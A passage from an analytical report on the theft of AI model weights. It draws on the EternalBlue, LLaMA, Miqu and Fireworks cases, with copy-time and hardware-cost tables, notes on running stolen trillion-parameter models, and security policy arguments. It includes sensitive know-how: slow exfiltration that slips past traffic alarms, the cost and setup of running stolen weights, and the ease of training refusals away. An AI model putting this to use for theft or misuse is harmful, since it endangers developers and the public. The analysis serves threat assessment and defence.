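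The evidence about skill is more mixed than the phrase "even a novice hacker" suggests. The two worst outbreaks probably came from states, which already had skilled people. Russian military hackers were behind NotPetya, and hackers linked to North Korea are the main suspects for WannaCry. Less capable groups also used the tools. Symantec describes many attackers rushing to deploy them after the release, and by that September criminals were using EternalBlue to steal from bank customers. Publication gave weaker groups a tool they could not have made, but the greatest damage came from groups that could build on it.

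WannaCry caused mass harm only four weeks after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. By comparison, Aum Shinrikyo spent years trying to make biological weapons, and Russian officers thought Ukraine would need at least six months to break the codes on its warheads. But EternalBlue was stolen before it was published, on an unknown date. The Shadow Brokers already had some of the NSA's tools in August 2016, and if EternalBlue was among them, at least nine months passed before WannaCry. Much of that delay was the group's own choice, since it was trying to sell the tools, and a thief who wanted to cause harm could have acted much sooner.

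### Patching as a remedy after theft

The NSA could limit the damage from the theft without finding the thief. Once Microsoft knew about the flaw and issued a patch, EternalBlue no longer worked directly on any computer that installed the patch, no matter who had a copy of the exploit. By refusing to sell Iran parts for its F-14s, the United States similarly made the planes less valuable without taking them back. A patch can work much faster, since the F-14s stayed useful for years.

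But an embargo needs only the supplier's cooperation, whereas a patch has to be installed by the owners of millions of computers. When WannaCry struck, the patch had been available for 59 days. Every infected NHS organisation had computers that were unpatched or ran versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available. The NHS's technology body had sent alerts in March and April, but it could not force hospitals to act. Before the attack it had inspected the security of 88 trusts, and none had passed.

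Crosignani and colleagues report that many firms avoid regular updates because they fear the updates will interfere with their other software. Even if 99 per cent of 100 million computers had a patch, a million would still be vulnerable. When NotPetya appeared, 105 days after the patch, enough computers were still unpatched for it to get into large companies. Once inside, it could spread to patched computers too.

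The remedy also requires the owner to know about the theft and be willing to disclose the flaw. The CIA did not know that its tools had been stolen, and its unit had not prepared what the task force called "mitigation packages" for use if the tools became public. The NSA had a conflict of interest, because telling Microsoft about a flaw would end the agency's own use of the exploit. Microsoft argued that governments should report such flaws instead of keeping them. Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, replied that reporting all of them would be "unilateral disarmament". The agency's former director Keith Alexander said that it already reported about 90 per cent. However, the agency would keep the flaws it found most useful, and these may also be the most dangerous to lose.

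Patching helped American systems mostly escape WannaCry. Critics of the NSA asked how much worse the damage would have been if the Shadow Brokers had published the tools in 2014, or before Microsoft had a patch ready.

### Why a patch cannot disable stolen weights

EternalBlue depended on a single flaw in Windows, which Microsoft could fix. A model's abilities are in its weights, so fixing other software would not disable a stolen copy.

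Software companies could still patch the flaws that a thief exploited with the model's help, but if the model was good at finding flaws, the thief could use it to look for others. For a defender, such a model would be more like the team that wrote EternalBlue than like EternalBlue itself. Buckeye shows that even human hackers can cause this kind of trouble. It used a second Windows flaw that Microsoft didn't know about, and Microsoft patched it only in March 2019, three years after the first known attack. Symantec found a version of Buckeye's exploit tool that somebody had built eleven days after that patch.

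Developers could reduce the danger before a theft. The CIA's review implies that whoever builds a dangerous tool should also prepare for its loss. Developers of a model could use it to search for flaws in common software and report them to the software's makers, so that a thief who later ran the same search would find fewer. The makers would still need time to write patches, and users would need time to install them. The method also works only for software, because nobody can send out an update that protects people from a biological virus.

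Hardware is the main reason to expect misuse to start more slowly with stolen weights than with stolen hacking tools. The WannaCry program was less than four megabytes, ran on ordinary office computers, and used each victim's machine to help attack others. A frontier model needs costly hardware that few of its victims would own, so a thief would have to find suitable computers before doing any harm with the model.

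## The LLaMA leak and the cost of copying weights

In early 2023, the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA leaked to the public about a week after Meta began offering the model to outside researchers. It is the best-known case of a large company's weights becoming public against its wishes. Meta was already sending the weights to researchers after checking who they were, so nobody needed to break into its network. The leak is therefore a test of whether a company can protect weights by screening the people who receive them.

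### How LLaMA got out

Meta announced LLaMA in late February 2023. Members of the AI community could request access, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, but Meta did not release it as a public chatbot. Meta said it wanted to encourage research into AI's problems. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society. They received the weights and could run the model on their own computers. *Runaway LLaMA* lists LLaMA's four sizes as 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, which for most purposes are the same thing as weights.

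On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests for access, somebody posted a torrent of LLaMA on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A torrent lets people downloading a file pass pieces of it to one another, and anyone who has finished can keep supplying it. There was no central copy to delete, so Meta could not recall the model.

The next day, a user wrote that he had finished the download and was running the smallest version in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact*. The best gaming graphics cards had 24 gigabytes at the time, so a powerful home computer could run it. Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits with some loss of quality, could shrink that version from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, small enough for an ordinary laptop.

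Screening therefore delayed public access to LLaMA by about a week, and the difficulty of running the model delayed its first users by about a day. The one-day figure somewhat understates the difficulty of running a stolen model, because it comes from an enthusiast with good equipment, and the largest version needed much more memory. Meta had also designed LLaMA for other people to run, whereas someone who stole a closed model might have to work out how its developer ran it.

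### What the screening could not do

In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that Meta's vetting and safeguards appeared to have been minimal (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023, from Hawley's office). They complained that the full model was now available to anyone in the world "without monitoring or oversight".

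The senators may have been right about the vetting, but the early reports did not identify who posted the files. It could have been an approved researcher, someone who had lied on the application, or someone who took the files from a researcher's computer. Stricter checks would have helped most against an applicant who lied, and less against an honest researcher who had poor security or who believed that everybody should have the model.

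A leak would also have been hard to prevent with better screening because there were so many recipients. If each recipient independently had a one in a thousand chance of leaking the weights, through carelessness or on purpose, the chance of at least one leak would be about 1 per cent with ten recipients and about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>) with a thousand. A reliability of 99.9 per cent is very high for people a company knows only from an application form. The American nuclear forces remove several per cent of their screened and supervised staff in a typical year.

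Meta also gave up the controls that make screening more effective. Someone who works with a warhead has a second person beside them and a supervisor who watches for changes in behaviour, but a researcher with a complete copy of LLaMA could use it alone, at home, for as long as they liked. Meta could have kept the weights on its own machines and given researchers remote access, which it could have revoked after a breach. That would have ruled out some of the research Meta wanted to encourage, because studying how a model works internally often requires the weights.

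### A customer's employee leaks a Mistral model

A model from the French company Mistral leaked in a similar way less than a year later, although Mistral had shared it with far fewer organisations. On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. VentureBeat reported that a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that the model took instructions in the same format as Mistral's models, and some guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

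Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that the model was Mistral's and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He said it was an old model that Mistral had hurriedly built for a few selected customers by retraining Llama 2, a later Meta model. The leaked copy was quantised and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show where a copy came from.

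Mensch's explanation is the only public evidence about the culprit, and Mistral had an interest in blaming someone outside the company. If he was right, Mistral's staff screening was irrelevant, because the leaker worked for somebody else. Even "a few" customers may have included hundreds of people with access. The watermark may have helped Mistral trace the leak, but it could not prevent it. A watermark might do more to deter a customer who fears a lawsuit than an anonymous thief.

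Quantisation did not make the copy useless either. The Decoder reported that the model matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest published model, in most early tests by users, and that on one test only GPT-4 did better. Another user soon posted a version converted back to a larger format, which cannot restore the lost detail but can make further training easier. A company that gives its partners only a compressed model should therefore expect a leak to reveal most of what the full model can do.

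Mistral did not visibly try to get the model back. Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". He had little reason to worry, since the model was old and Mistral was already working on better ones. Neither fact would reassure a developer that had withheld a model because it was dangerous.

### Large open-weight models become routine

Vice called the LLaMA leak the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had reached the public. Companies now publish much larger models on purpose. In December 2025, Mistral released a model with 675 billion parameters (Mistral AI, *Mistral Large 3*, 2025). Its smaller Mistral Small 4, which TestingCatalog covered in March 2026, has 119 billion, nearly twice as many as the largest LLaMA.

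Mistral replaced Large 3 with Large 4 in October 2026. It first offered the model through its own service, then put the weights on Hugging Face on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4* reports that the model has about 1.05 trillion parameters. That is about 16 times as many as the largest LLaMA. By Mistral's own account, Chinese open models still score higher on a widely used index of ability.

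Organisations also have practical reasons to run such models themselves. After intruders broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company analysed the attack with an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own computers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this kept the attacker's data and the credentials in it from leaving the company's systems.

A published model can still be harmful. Mistral acknowledges that Large 4 could make real cyberattacks easier, and says the model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about them. That figure comes from Mistral's own tests of the model as published, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Mistral's licence requires companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement, a requirement that will constrain established businesses much more than criminals.

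A leak like LLaMA's would attract little attention today, because anyone can download a better model. The leaks of 2023 and 2024 are therefore better evidence of how fast weights spread than of how much harm a stolen frontier model could do.

### How long copying takes

The size of a weights file is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bytes used to store each one:

file size = parameters × bytes per parameter

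The largest LLaMA had 65 billion parameters. At 2 bytes each, the file was 130 gigabytes. Network speeds are normally given in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so the time to copy a file is:

time = 8 × file size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

The table applies this to several models at three speeds. A good home connection can reach 1 gigabit a second, and links of 10 gigabits or more are common in data centres. The number of bytes per parameter is an assumption, because the same model can be stored in several formats.

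| Model | Bytes per parameter | File size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 2 | 14 GB | 19 minutes | 2 minutes | 11 seconds |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 2 | 130 GB | 2.9 hours | 17 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Mistral Large 3, 675 billion | 1 | 675 GB | 15 hours | 1.5 hours | 9 minutes |
| Mistral Large 4, 1.05 trillion | 2 | 2.1 TB | 47 hours | 4.7 hours | 28 minutes |
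| Mistral Large 4, 1.05 trillion | 1 | 1.05 TB | 23 hours | 2.3 hours | 14 minutes |
| Mistral Large 4, 1.05 trillion | 0.5 | 525 GB | 12 hours | 1.2 hours | 7 minutes |

These are minimum times, because real transfers rarely use the whole capacity of a connection. A thief inside the building could avoid the network with a portable drive. A single drive can hold all of Large 4, and one that writes a gigabyte a second would take about 18 minutes to copy the 1.05-terabyte version.

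Large 4 consists of many specialised parts and activates only a few at a time, so each step of a calculation uses only about 52 billion of its parameters. This makes the model cheaper to run, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to steal it, because different steps use different parts and a thief has to copy them all.

The sizes of the leading closed models are not public, so outsiders cannot do the same calculation for them. If one were ten times as large as Large 4, copying it at 1 byte per parameter would take at least 2.3 hours at 10 gigabits a second, or nearly a day at 1 gigabit. The longer transfer would give the owner more time to notice, but only if someone were monitoring the network. The CIA did not monitor users of the network Joshua Schulte stole from, so it could say only that he had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The largest LLaMA is smaller than 180 gigabytes,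 and the size of Large 4 falls well within that range.

A patient thief might copy the weights slowly. Copying 1.05 terabytes over 30 days requires only about 3.2 megabits a second, less than many video streams use. An alarm triggered by sudden bursts of traffic would probably miss this. A low enough egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave a protected network, could make the theft take much longer.

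### Copying compared with training

Sending data out of a commercial cloud costs very roughly 10 cents a gigabyte, so moving the 1.05-terabyte version of Large 4 would cost about $105. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, or about 700,000 and two million times as much. This comparison mixes different models because the sizes of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are secret, but even if GPT-4 were ten times as large as Large 4, training it would still have cost more than 70,000 times as much as copying it. Both training estimates are for models from 2023, and the best models of 2026 probably cost more to train.

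Most of the cost of stealing weights is in getting access to the file. RAND estimates that a leading state would spend $10 million on a standard operation and $1 billion on a highest-priority one. The first figure is about a twentieth of what Gemini Ultra reportedly cost to train, and the second is about five times that training cost. A state might still pay $1 billion if it lacked the chips or researchers to train a comparable model, or didn't want to wait.

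Once someone has stolen a model's weights and shared them, others can copy them without breaking in again. The people who downloaded LLaMA from 4chan needed only an internet connection and some disk space.

### The public record of weight theft

Bengio and colleagues reported no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although LLaMA and the Mistral model had leaked by then. Both can be true if theft means taking weights from a developer that has not shared them. Meta and Mistral had both given the weights to outsiders, and somebody then passed them on without permission. This also explains how RAND could count one or two leaked models in 2024 without describing a break-in. Counting every unauthorised copy as stolen would give a different total.

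Some developers have recently accused other companies of copying their models without taking the weights. In early 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI made similar complaints to Congress about DeepSeek. The method, distillation, trains one model on the answers of another. The copier has to train the imitation itself, and the original weights stay with the developer. Screening the developer's staff does nothing to prevent this, because the copier only needs to pass as a customer.

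The nearest thing to a confirmed theft since December 2025 happened at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. On 24 October intruders got into its development machines through a cloud provider that had been attacked the day before, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that on 9 November Fireworks acknowledged that the first breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts.

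How much the intruders gained is unclear. Two Chinese-language reports say that the affected material included model weights, but *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) calls them unfinished and *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) calls them incomplete. A model whose training was interrupted may work quite well, while a file with some of its weights missing may not work at all. Fireworks also said that the breach "impacted" the models, which could mean that the intruders copied them or only that they could reach them. None of these reports names a frontier developer's model among those affected.

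Fireworks linked the first breach to a financially motivated criminal group and described the attacks as part of a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals take over a company's access to AI models and resell it. Google's security researchers have seen this cost a single victim more than $100,000 in a day. The criminals run the model on the victim's computers, so they don't need the weights or their own hardware. That may be one reason thefts of weights are rare in the public record.

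The case also shows how long an owner can take to learn what it has lost, even after discovering an intrusion. 杨 reports that when Fireworks issued its first bulletin, on 9 October, it had found no sign that anyone had reached customers' models. Fireworks needed another month, and help from an outside security firm, to find out that somebody had. The customers depended on Fireworks to tell them, and the second breach began at a supplier that many of them had probably never heard of. A developer that stores its weights with another company also relies on the staff and security of that company and its suppliers.

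No frontier developer appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of its weights by early November 2026, though a theft might have gone undetected or undisclosed.

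## What it takes to run a stolen frontier model

Nobody has publicly described running a stolen frontier model, so the best evidence comes from people who run large open-weight models built by others. Like a thief, they start with a file of weights. They need accelerator chips (processors designed for AI calculations) with enough memory to hold the weights, a description of the model's architecture, inference software, and someone who can make these work together. For long tasks they also need a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions.

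Much of the evidence concerns Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than two and a half times as many as Mistral's Large 4. Moonshot helped people use K3, so a stolen closed model of the same size would probably be harder to run.

### Fitting the weights into memory

A large model runs at a useful speed only if its weights are in the accelerator chips' memory. The biggest models do not fit on one chip, so operators spread them over several, usually eight in one server. NVIDIA's H200 chip has 141 GB of memory, so an eight-chip server has 1,128 GB.

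The version of Large 4 that uses one byte per parameter takes up 1.05 TB, which would leave only 78 GB free on this server, or less than 10 GB per chip. That space has to hold intermediate results for every conversation in progress, and these take up more memory as the conversation gets longer. A thief might get the model to start but would have little room for long documents or for several tasks at once. The *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide*, Moonshot's instructions for an earlier model with about a trillion parameters, gives 16 H200s as the minimum for running the one-byte version with long inputs. This suggests that eight are too few.

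Quantising Large 4 to four bits, or half a byte, per parameter would shrink it to about 525 GB and leave 603 GB free. Moonshot released a later model, Kimi K2 Thinking, at four bits, and Hugging Face's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* lists eight H200s as the minimum for it, half as many as before. Real four-bit files are somewhat larger than the calculation suggests because developers keep some weights at higher precision. K3 would take 1.4 TB at exactly half a byte per parameter, but a user on Hugging Face gives its actual size as about 1.56 TB. If Large 4 were larger by the same proportion, it would need about 585 GB, which would still fit easily.

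Compressing a stolen model may reduce its quality, especially if the model, unlike Moonshot's K3, was not designed to run at four bits. But a thief can avoid that loss by renting a second server.

### What a month costs

AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists Amazon's cloud prices for such servers before an update due in October 2026. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of the free inference program SGLang, recommends how many chips to use for one copy of K3. The table combines those prices and chip counts. The first row is the calculation for Large 4 at four bits. A month is 30 days of continuous use.

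| Model | Chips for one copy | Price per hour | Price per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4, four bits | 8 H200 | $47.76 | $34,400 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 H200 | $95.52 | $68,800 |
| Kimi K3 | 8 B300 | $112.32 | $80,900 |
| Kimi K3 | 32 H100 | $166.11 | $119,600 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 B200 | $197.68 | $142,300 |

RAND imagined a serious criminal group with a $1 million budget. If the group spent all of it on chips, it could run Large 4 for more than two years or K3 on B300s for about a year. Running Large 4 for a month costs less than 1/2,000 of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

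The price of renting this hardware is rising, though. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reports that in January 2026 AWS raised the price of a server with eight H200s from $34.61 an hour to $39.80 in most regions. The server now costs $47.76 an hour, 38 per cent more than before that increase. Higher prices are inconvenient for a thief, but much less serious than an embargo on parts.

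A thief can rent servers from a cloud company, which replaces the chips that fail. The company could cut the thief off, as the United States cut off parts for Iran's F-14s, but it would first have to recognise the thief. That would be hard, because many businesses rent the same servers to run open-weight models. The company could check who is paying, but a thief might use a front company or somebody else's account.

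### Architecture and software

Weights are useless without software that carries out the right calculations in the right order. For K3, this software was ready on the day of release. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, another free inference program, explains how much work this took. K3's architecture is unusual, so vLLM's programmers had to redesign how the program stores intermediate results. Moonshot told them about the architecture in advance and helped with the design, while NVIDIA and AMD contributed code for their chips.

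Someone who stole only the weights of a closed model would get no such help. They would have to work out the architecture, then write or adapt software to run the model. They would also need to know how the developer marks the different parts of a conversation, such as the user's request and the results from a tool. K3 uses its own small program for this instead of the usual text template, and according to vLLM's guide, K3 sometimes produces tool calls in a format that its own software does not recognise.

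These difficulties would probably delay a skilled thief more than stop one. Much of the work on K3 was meant to make it fast, and a thief can accept a slow model. For example, vLLM's programmers raised K3's speed for a single user from 118 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second to 370 by having a small model draft several tokens at a time for K3 to check. A thief would also notice a badly wrong guess about the architecture, because the model would produce nonsense. Smaller mistakes might go unnoticed and make the model less capable.

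An insider who can copy the weights may also be able to copy the inference code, which is likely to be far smaller. Having the code would remove most of this obstacle.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that a thief might need to know the exact architecture, which the weights do not always reveal, and would need some understanding of machine learning (Rodriguez and Harris, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, 2024). He called these requirements "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. Running a stolen model is much easier than training one, as he said, but it could still be too hard for most criminals.

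### How much skill it takes

Within days of K3's release, a user posted a report on Hugging Face about running it on 16 H200s in two servers. The user first tried vLLM's program, but a fault made it load about 130 GB of weights onto each chip instead of the expected 98 GB. That left too little memory to do anything useful, and doubling the number of chips hardly helped. One of the recommended settings also caused an error because it worked only on newer chips. vLLM's ready-made recipe, *Kimi K3*, includes that setting in its command for H200s and lists K3 as "verified" on them.

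The user then switched to SGLang's program, which worked after two fixes. One set which network connection the servers used, and the other stopped 16 processes from interfering with one another's temporary files. K3 then took 13 minutes to start and produced 16.8 tokens a second for a single request, which is faster than most people read.

This work took the ordinary skills of someone who runs large computers, and nothing in the report suggests that it took a team. The user could choose between two programs, both with published instructions. Slightly older models are even easier to run. Moonshot's guide to Kimi K2.6, a copy of which is on Hugging Face, gives a single command that starts the model on one server. For Kimi K2.5, Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, written for users of a computing centre, covers the whole process from installation to known problems.

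Once the software works, the thief can save the settings and pass them on with the weights. The weights therefore need no permanent maintenance staff, unlike Afghanistan's Black Hawks.

AI also reduces the skill that a thief needs. The Hugging Face user described the scripts for starting K3 as "generated", which probably means that an AI model wrote them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, found that models' success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour had risen from less than 5 per cent in late 2023 to more than 40 per cent. Newer models can manage longer tasks. A stolen model can't help until it is running, but a thief could ask a commercial model for help. That model would have little reason to refuse, since questions about memory errors and network settings are the same whether or not the weights are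 stolen.

AI models would be less reliable helpers with a secret architecture than with K3, because they would have no published instructions to draw on. Still, much of the work is reading error messages and trying again, which they are good at.

### One copy or thousands of agents

A single copy is enough for a thief who wants advice on a few questions or help with one attack, but it is an expensive way to use AI. If the Hugging Face user's 16 chips served one request at a time for a month, they would produce about 44 million tokens at nearly $1,600 per million. With 54 requests at once, they produced about 147 tokens a second in total, which lowers the cost to about $180 per million. Customers can buy K3's output for $15 per million tokens, according to GMI Cloud's *Kimi K3*.

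In 2024, Nevo estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, or less than $5 per million. A busy, well-tuned service may achieve that, but a thief with one server and few users would not. Stealing a model just to save on fees would therefore make little sense. The thief would have to want something that no seller offers, such as a more capable model or one without safeguards.

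Some uses require running many sessions of the model at once. A criminal might want thousands of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) to search for weaknesses in different companies' networks, and the server would have to hold the intermediate results for every agent. Umans, a company that began serving Kimi K3 on its release day without a partnership with its developer, Moonshot, reports in *Kimi K3 from day zero* that 16 B200 GPUs could hold about 150 sessions of 150,000 tokens each.

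At that rate, running 3,000 agents would take 320 chips and cost about $2.8 million a month at AWS's prices. Running 30,000 would take 3,200 chips and cost about $28 million a month. These figures account only for memory, so each agent might run slowly if all of them were busy at once. The Hugging Face user's 54 requests each got fewer than three tokens a second, though on older chips.

Large numbers of chips are also hard to find. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, written in spring 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis compared renting a cluster of them to buying drugs. GMI Cloud reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving K3 to customers. GMI rents out such clusters, so it has a reason to stress how many chips people need, but running thousands of agents would take far more than 64. A new customer asking for hundreds of chips at short notice would be much more conspicuous than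 one asking for eight, so cloud companies have a better chance of stopping thieves who place large orders.

A state may not need to rent chips. SGLang's guide includes settings for running K3 on 32 of Huawei's Ascend cards, so a Chinese operator could run one copy without American chips. American export controls could still limit how many copies China ran, because those copies would use hardware that Chinese companies also need.

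### What the weights may lack

A developer's products contain more than the model, and the other parts can greatly affect how well it performs. The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to learn to play without instructions. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the games, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own methods of managing its memory.

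These were the best results from each harness, and Astra got them at different levels of reasoning effort. At the highest level, it scored 62.7 per cent with the worse harness and 98.6 per cent with the better one. With reasoning effort set to none, the gap was larger, with scores of 35.2 and 96.7 per cent. The better harness was also cheaper and used 49 per cent fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved with both.

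Two features explain most of the difference. OpenAI described them in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored badly on the same games. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record became too long. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and replaced the record with a summary when it grew too long. These changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

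A thief could probably rebuild most of this. To keep the reasoning, the thief only has to leave it in the text that goes back into the model. OpenAI hides Astra's reasoning from customers, but anyone running the model would have it, because the model produces it as text like any other output. The thief could also prompt the model to write the summaries. These might work less well than OpenAI's, since Astra may have learned a particular format, but a few days of experiments would probably recover much of the benefit.

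Outsiders have already built other harnesses for Astra. One, called PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run code, and it made maps, planning programs and small libraries for particular games. PRO-LONG's developers had access to OpenAI's service, so their success doesn't prove that a thief could do the same with only the weights.

Even without any of this, the thief would have a very capable model. Astra's 62.7 per cent was a record for the standard harness. The games also reward a model for remembering what it has tried, so a plain harness may be less of a handicap in shorter tasks, such as answering a technical question.

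### How a stolen model ages

A stolen model gets no updates, so free models eventually catch up with it. This is the closest it comes to depending on maintenance. Several groups have tried to measure how long free models take to catch up.

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. That was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October estimate for the same field.

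| Source | Ability | Gap between open and closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, for 2025 | General | About a year |
| AISI, for most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

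AISI gave the models 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to attack. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. Attacking one simulated company network took 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in that attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The networks had no defenders, so the test does not measure how either model would do against a well-protected company.

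The true gap may be longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, found that it is almost twice as long as public tests suggest, perhaps because developers of open models prepare for those tests. Open models may also take longer to catch up on the hardest tasks. When AISI and its American counterpart tested K3 on turning software flaws into working exploits, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI also warned that its July result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

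If the gap stays between four months and a year, stolen weights will lose their advantage over free ones much faster than Iran's F-14s wore out. The thief might then prefer a free model, since other companies will run it cheaply. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But the gap could grow, for instance if the companies that now publish their best models stopped. A stolen model would then keep its value longer.

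### Is it still worth protecting weights?

Whether it is worth protecting the weights of a model that is only months ahead of what anyone can download depends on what the defender fears, as Nevo said when Rodriguez put a similar point to him. In a contest between countries, it matters that newer models will overtake the stolen one, although Nevo thought a theft could still give the thief years of advantage. He was more worried about someone using a model to do something terrible. A model that can help with that will still be able to after its developer releases a better one.

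Nevo's reply is convincing for a danger that defenders cannot remove. If a model could guide someone through making a biological weapon, a newer model would not make that guidance any less useful. An old model does become somewhat less useful for hacking, because defenders can use newer models to find and fix the flaws it would have found. But this would happen slowly, because many computers stay unpatched, as WannaCry and NotPetya showed.

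His reply doesn't account for open-weight models, however. If one reaches the same dangerous ability six months later, protecting the closed model will have delayed access to that ability by only six months. Such a delay is less useful where defenders have no good way to prepare, unless the developers of open models also withhold the dangerous ability or filter it out.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disputes the view that companies cannot protect AI systems from the most capable states, or could do so only by slowing their research too much. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay from around the time OpenAI released GPT-4.5, he concedes much of that view. An attacker has to succeed only once, and Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of an Iranian nuclear plant, reportedly cost about a billion dollars. No company was more than a few months ahead of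 its closest rival, so none could accept security measures that halved its speed.

Brundage proposes protecting fewer things. He expects most secrets about training methods to leak, because a researcher can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two. A model's weights can run to a trillion numbers, which is far too many to memorise, and a file that large has to leave through a limited number of cables. Almost everyone who uses the model, including most of the developer's own staff, can do so without touching the file. Companies that secure the internet's most valuable cryptographic keys work in a similar way. Billions of people depend on those keys every day, but hardly anyone can reach them. He thinks governments and companies could share the cost of building this kind of protection for weights.

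He wants to make stealing a model cost much more than building an equivalent one, as he thinks is already true of nuclear weapons, but he does not expect perfect security. This aim is sensible against a state or a large company, which can choose to build a model instead of stealing one. Open models make it easier to achieve, since a rival that waits a few months may get an equivalent model for free. Rising training costs make it harder, because they increase what a thief can save.

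Making a frontier model cost more to steal than to train is less useful against a criminal group that could never spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Such a group will ask only whether it can afford the theft, and whether the stolen model would do something that a free one won't. Strong security would still keep most of these groups out. But if a state or an insider stole the weights and passed them on, a group would need only chips and someone to set them up.

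Brundage also admits that confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in use and releases the key only to approved machines and software, could not yet handle the largest models. He argues that the problem is solvable but does not claim that companies had solved it.

### What stops each kind of thief

Once thieves have the weights, the need for money and skill is a smaller obstacle than it is with aircraft or biological weapons, and it is smallest for states. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes state espionage organisations that can use government computers. The table leaves out the model's refusals because any of these thieves could remove them.

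| Thief | What they already have | What they lack | What is most likely to stop or delay them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone insider | Access, and perhaps the inference code and the skill to use it | Chips, which cost at least tens of thousands of dollars a month for a very large model | Screening and limits on access. The cost of chips would not stop an insider from selling or publishing the file |
| Criminal group | Enough money for one copy and some technical skill | Access, and perhaps the architecture and inference code | The developer's security. If the group wants thousands of agents, the cost and scarcity of chips |
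| Rival company | Engineers, chips and software | Access, and an innocent explanation for its new model | The developer's security, fear of lawsuits, and the risk that its own staff would report it |
| State | Engineers, money, time and often its own chips | Access | The developer's security. A shortage of chips could limit how many agents it runs |

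## Insider cases at Google and OpenAI, and how AI companies screen staff

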